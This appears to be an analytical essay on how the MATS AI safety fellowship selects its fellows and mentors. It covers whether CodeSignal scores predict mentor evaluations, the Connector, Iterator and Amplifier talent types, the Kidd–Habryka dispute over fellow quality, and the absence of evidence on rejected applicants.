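Mathematics stands out for interpretability, while software engineering and soft skills stand out for oversight. The figure for mathematics in oversight streams is slightly positive, although the written summary describes it as strongly negative. Mathematicians have no reason to avoid these streams, but their mathematics may not help much there.

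Each column uses data from about 330 applicants, of whom at most 41 to 60 were ranked by that group, so a few mentors with strong preferences could produce a large figure. The negative figure for soft skills is especially doubtful because the ratings overlap and the model may not separate them well. An applicant deciding between two streams will learn more from the mentors' own pages than from these averages.

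### Being chosen and doing well

During the programme, mentors rate fellows on skill in their area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. These ratings can show whether the factors that get people admitted also correlate with good work.

Scores on CodeSignal, the commercial programming test, do not appear to predict mentor evaluations. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, which all used the same version of the test. Scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Their correlations with mentor evaluations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

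The collection treats this as strong evidence for dropping CodeSignal or giving it less weight. The practical case for doing so is reasonable, since *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that in cohort 10.0, combining the CodeSignal score with the composite added only 0.011 to the AUC for predicting who was ranked. But the low correlations don't show that programming ability is useless to a fellow, because mentors evaluate only the people who got in.

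Suppose a programme admits anyone who is either an excellent programmer or an excellent researcher. Nearly all the weaker programmers it admits will then be excellent researchers. Among its fellows, programming scores may therefore show no correlation with good work, or even a negative one, although programming skill helps everyone. MATS's selection is more complex, but the same problem applies. The samples are also small, at 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, so correlations as large as these could easily arise by chance.

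It is unclear whether the current coding test still uses CodeSignal. MATS doesn't name the company that runs the winter 2027 assessment, and *My MATS 11.0 application experience* calls the autumn 2026 test an "applied AI assessment" without naming a company either. The new format doesn't rule out CodeSignal, since cohort 10.0 used a custom test on the same platform. Whichever company runs it, the results from cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 concern an older test, so they aren't a good reason to neglect this one, which MATS still uses to help decide who reaches the streams.

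Other parts of the application did only a little better at predicting evaluations. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines CodeSignal with education, experience and, where available, reviewers' scores. Together they explained 8% of the variation in evaluations in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The paper's summary wrongly gives all three as below 25%, but the true figures may well be lower than those in its table. The models for 8.0 and 9.0 seem to have used nine measures on 67 and 55 fellows, respectively. With so few people, nine random measures would explain about 14% and 17% of the variation by chance. The result for 7.0 is no better than chance.

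Scores from MATS's central reviewers look more promising. They rated research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. In *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, these four scores explained 16% of the variation in one cohort and 18% in the other, compared with 5% and 6% for simple counts of skills that a language model found in CVs. Evidence of having led research is probably worth more than a long list of skills, though the full cohort 10.0 grading was more sophisticated than these counts.

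Having a referee from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than it predicted performance. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in cohort 9.0, fellows with such a referee averaged 7.65 out of ten in mentor evaluations, compared with 7.31 for the others. Knowing about the referee did not improve the prediction once the central reviewers' scores were taken into account. Fellows with referees from academic AI and machine learning had lower evaluations than the rest, 7.18 against 7.67, although applicants with such referees were more likely to be ranked a round later.

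Mentor evaluations are an imperfect measure of good work. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60–69% of the variation in the four ratings. This may be a halo effect, in which a mentor impressed by a fellow rates them highly on everything. The evaluations also agree only weakly with another measure of success, the grades reviewers give to the research plan each fellow writes. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* gives correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts.

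In May 2026 it was too early to tell whether the composite picks good researchers, because cohort 10.0 had just started. The closest available check was a five-hour engineering test that mentors had designed independently of MATS's scoring. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and test scores among the 87 applicants who finished the test. These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so their composites differed little and a low correlation was likely. The test also measured engineering, while half of the composite is about research.

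## Whether selection favours a narrow profile

Some critics believe MATS now chooses mostly people who are good at running machine-learning experiments and overlooks people who think hard about which experiments matter. Kidd agrees the balance has shifted that way but considers the change mostly an improvement.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorts talent into three types, based on its 31 anonymous interviews with senior people in AI safety in the winter and spring of 2024. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who turn theoretical arguments about AI into new, testable lines of research. Iterators are strong experimenters who make quick progress on existing lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to take part in research, but contribute most by managing people and projects. MATS stresses that the types are loose and that experienced researchers often fit more than one.

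In 2024, nearly every kind of organisation wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies, for example, wanted them because they had long backlogs of experiments. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more, because they were running short of managers. Few employers wanted another Connector. Most small organisations already had one as their founder and needed other people to test the founder's ideas. MATS decided to weight its intake towards Iterators while trying not to select against Amplifiers.

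One reader objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A Connector's main contribution may be to found a new organisation, and a survey of current employers can't measure the demand for that. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. The interviews are therefore better evidence of who could find a job in 2024 than of which people the field most lacked.

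In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They still preferred Iterators for technical work. But most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work of running experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was growing too, especially in governance. Research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. MATS told a reader that AI companies now wanted people closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with exceptional taste.

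These are forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. Kidd's forecast on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 was slightly different: Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. In a review of the published evidence, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable. Still, the forecasts all suggest that running experiments quickly will count for less on its own. Someone who can also choose good experiments, or manage other people's, is in a safer position.

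Kidd also said that MATS remains very open to Connectors. He named several among its alumni, including Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research organisation Timaeus. He also counted Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, as a Connector to some extent.

### The argument over fellows' quality

The main dispute took place in late 2025, under Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd argued that AI safety gives researchers too much status compared with people who start organisations or train others. He also argued that the field could grow quickly without losing quality, because programmes such as MATS could keep their standards high.

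Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought this was naive. When Kidd replied that MATS had raised its bar with every programme for four years, Habryka answered that the quality of the median fellow had obviously fallen over the last few cohorts. He added that by the end of a programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

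Habryka gave two explanations. As a programme becomes more prestigious, more people learn to look like the applicants it wants, which makes good applicants harder to recognise. And the companies that hire machine-learning researchers have the most money and the most attractive jobs, so a programme that supplies people to the job market will gradually shift towards supplying those companies. Habryka accepted that recent fellows might be better at machine learning, but thought they contributed less to the field.

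Kidd responded that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. It accepted 100% of prospective mentors in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026.

These figures don't show that fellows improved. Suppose a programme once took the best 33 of 100 applicants and now takes the best 86 of 2,000. Its acceptance rate has fallen from 33% to 4.3%. But if only 50 of the 2,000 are as good as the weakest person it used to admit, 36 of its new fellows are worse than anyone it took before. Another reader made this point in general terms, and Kidd agreed that the rates weren't meant to settle the matter by themselves. Habryka went further, saying that a falling rate is exactly what one would expect if more people were trying to game the process. The rate is useful to applicants as a measure of competition, though its long fall may have ended,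 since MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026.

Kidd's other evidence was that mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had all risen consistently, though he had no charts ready. The CodeSignal scores are weak evidence because they didn't predict mentor evaluations in the cohorts where MATS could check. Habryka suspected that mentor ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and that more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research, which he saw as "a feature, not a bug".

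The two largely agree about what changed. Kidd conceded that the share of strong Connectors in each cohort seemed to have fallen, although he thought their number had generally risen as the programme grew. He also pointed out that most of the technical mentors Habryka admired cared mainly about research ability and believed that fellows could learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka accepted that fellows often could, but he objected to recruiting people who didn't seem to care much about existential risk in the first place.

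It's unclear how many such people there are. Kidd thought Habryka's claim about half the fellows was wrong, and both were relying on personal experience. Someone who had been a fellow in cohorts 4.0 and 8.0 said that some people in 8.0 seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned. In a poll this fellow ran, a significant minority said they had preordered a new book on the subject by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. That's a poor test of understanding, since plenty of people who know the argument wouldn't buy the book. Habryka probably exaggerated, but the complaint had some basis.

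People also disagree about whether every fellow needs to be concerned about existential risk. In a related discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that someone who doesn't believe in the risk can still build excellent research tools out of curiosity or pride in the work. Habryka replied that such a person could satisfy the same motives by making AI more powerful, usually for more money. Because MATS has little control over what people do afterwards, Habryka thinks it should select for motivation.

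Kidd estimates that only about 2% of alumni work on making AI more capable at the leading companies. About 80% work on AI safety, including the 22% of all alumni who do so at for-profit companies. These totals include the early cohorts that Habryka preferred, so a recent change might not show up in them. Some critics also think that safety work at those companies does more harm than good. If they're right, the 22% isn't reassuring.

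### What the mentor evaluations show

*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* partly tests Kidd's and Habryka's claims about a trend. It averages the mentors' four ratings of each fellow into a score out of ten.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean | Median | Scored 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 7.25 | 25% |
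| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 7.50 | 40% |

When Kidd and Habryka argued, cohort 8.0 was the latest to have finished. Its median score was the same as that of cohort 6.0, a year earlier, so the scores show neither the consistent rise Kidd claimed nor the fall Habryka claimed. Cohort 9.0 did better, probably by more than chance would explain, but one cohort isn't enough to establish a trend. The table starts in summer 2024, so it can't show whether fellows were better or worse in 2022 and 2023.

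Habryka could still be right even though the scores stayed flat. Mentors who care mainly about experiments may be generous when they rate a fellow's knowledge of AI safety. They also tend to rate the same fellow similarly on everything, so a loss of understanding might hardly affect the total. Habryka wanted to see each mentor's ratings over time, which would be a much better test. If the same people had rated several cohorts, a change in their scores would be harder to attribute to a change of mentors.

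Average quality may also be the wrong measure. The person who attended both 4.0 and 8.0 thought quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very impressive people and more very incompetent ones in 4.0. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that early cohorts may have been worse on average and still achieved more, because a few exceptional people do most of the important work. This is plausible, but the evaluations offer little support for it. The share of fellows who scored 8 or more was no lower in 8.0 or 9.0 than in 6.0, and a rating out of ten can't distinguish a very good researcher from someone who changes the field.

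### Deep thinkers and newcomers

A MATS mentor who joined the exchange complained instead that most of the projects at a recent display of fellows' posters had looked shallow. The mentor cared less about whether fellows worried about existential risk than about whether they wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. The mentor recalled spending a 2017 research internship mostly sitting and thinking, producing only some blog posts, and believed that this had encouraged deeper thinking later.

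Fellows have good reasons not to do the same. Three months is a short time for deep work, and a finished paper helps their careers more than three months of thought, even when the mentor would prefer the thought. One reader suspected that competition for extension funding made this worse. Kidd answered that 75% of all fellows in the latest programme had received extensions, so the pressure might not be very strong. But fellows also have to find jobs afterwards. The mentor had responded by choosing fellows who seemed happy to think for the whole programme without producing anything easy to show. Someone who wants to work this way should look for a mentor who explicitly allows it.

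One person who had considered applying had no PhD, no coding skills and no background in AI, and was no longer early in their career. They wanted a stream where they could think, write and have someone challenge their ideas until they had a thesis worth pursuing. But most mentors seemed to want to test very specific hypotheses, and the person was unsure whether to apply.

MATS has since become somewhat broader. Applicants for summer 2026 could choose from five tracks: Empirical, Theory, Policy and Strategy, Technical Governance, and Compute Infrastructure. For winter 2027 there are seven, including Biosecurity and Founding and Field-Building, the latter of which fits Kidd's argument about founders. These tracks give Amplifiers and people with experience outside machine learning more places to apply. They help people with no relevant experience less. Even theory streams that don't require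 machine learning usually require other technical skills. For autumn 2026, MATS listed one that required mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate.

The former fellow from 4.0 and 8.0 thought that MATS should measure something besides academic record, coding and machine-learning experience. They gave the example of a fellow who had built a test of how AI models respond to users with delusions, which required noticing a problem that others had missed. They also suggested a test without internet access, in which applicants would explain, for instance, why training might lead an AI system to seek power. People could memorise good answers once they knew the questions, so such a test would be better at identifying complete ignorance than original thinking.

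MATS claimed in its 2024 report that, other things being equal, a longer list of papers or a faster CodeSignal test identifies the better Iterator. A reader replied that people can game both, that papers vary enormously in the work they take, and that good senior engineers don't rush. MATS basically agreed and said it didn't want to rely too heavily on either. The research-taste test it now uses and Nanda's research task are better responses than that assurance because both let applicants show their judgment directly, though neither tests whether a person understands the case for existential risk.

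### Degrees

Selection could also be narrow in the credentials it rewards. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' level of education:

| Cohort | Doctorate | Master's degree | Bachelor's degree | No college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% |
| 7.0 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| 8.0 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% |
| 9.0 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% |
| 10.0 (incomplete) | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% |

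The table shows applicants becoming more formally qualified from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0, although the analysis's written summary says the opposite. The sudden fall in doctorates in 10.0 is probably an error or a change in how MATS recorded them, because the figures for that cohort add up to only 75% and the missing quarter could easily include most of the people with doctorates.

Fellows don't seem to have become more qualified. In summer 2023, MATS reported that 88% had at least a bachelor's degree and 13% had a PhD. By January 2026, according to Kidd, the figures were about 80% and 15%. The share without a bachelor's degree therefore rose from about 12% to about 20%, which is hard to reconcile with a selection process that mainly favours credentials.

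In a comment on the EA Forum, Kidd wrote that a PhD isn't necessary for AI safety research. But he said that the shortage of founders, field-builders and grantmakers had produced a "highly elite set of programs and job market", and hoped that the field would become more open.

### How the choice of mentors shapes the choice of fellows

Mentors choose the fellows, so MATS determines much of the mix of fellows when it chooses the mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for about 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisers rated the prospective mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, then added some from between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research and offset any bias among the advisers. Interpretability researchers did relatively badly that round, while researchers in evaluations and oversight did well.

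Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that governance researchers have also tended to get low ratings, even though many of the advisers work in governance. Kidd thought good governance research might be harder to do. Whatever the reason, a policy applicant has fewer mentors to choose from than an equally strong engineer.

Another commenter under Kidd's post accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replacing them with people who worked on easy ones. Kidd said the accusation referred to two mentors, whom MATS had dropped on the advice of its selection committee and after feedback from past fellows, though he thought both did important research. The commenter confirmed this was who they meant and admitted not knowing the details. They also called MATS the best-run organisation they had encountered, but didn't think deferring to a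 committee excused its choices.

Two mentors are weak evidence of a purge, but there are other signs that theoretical work has become less prominent. One participant in the LessWrong discussion counted only two mentors in a recent round who studied the basic principles of agency, compared with about six in a much smaller early round. The participant wasn't certain of the figures, but they fit Kidd's description of a shift from theoretical to empirical work.

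MATS has limited power to correct this by overruling mentors. Kidd describes mentors as its main clients, since they volunteer their time and the best of them only want to work with the strongest fellows. But mentors may think more about finishing the current project than about what a fellow will do in five years. The most practical way for MATS to get a wider range of fellows is to accept a wider range of mentors, as it already does to some extent by adding some from below the usual cut-off.

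### The missing comparison

No published evidence shows whether MATS turns away people it should take. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published comparison-group results or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The auditor considered MATS one of the more transparent programmes, but MATS's evidence about its own effect came mainly from asking alumni.

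Programmes may miss good people. The audit cites a senior researcher who looked back at early impressions of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out best had initially seemed only "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The auditor proposed comparing applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it, for example by checking who works in AI safety 18 months later. MATS could begin with the 63 people it put on the waiting list for summer 2026. Any one programme has few people near its cut-off, so several might have to pool their data. When another reader suggested choosing at random among strong applicants for one round, Kidd objected that weaker choices would waste the best mentors' time when there might be only a few years left before very powerful AI. His objection doesn't apply to the auditor's proposal, which would use decisions MATS has already made.

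Even this comparison would answer only part of the critics' question, because applicants who narrowly miss out have mostly done well on the same measures as those who get in. To find out whether MATS overlooks original thinkers with weak technical records, someone would have to follow applicants it rejected much earlier in the selection process, or admit a few of them and see how they do.
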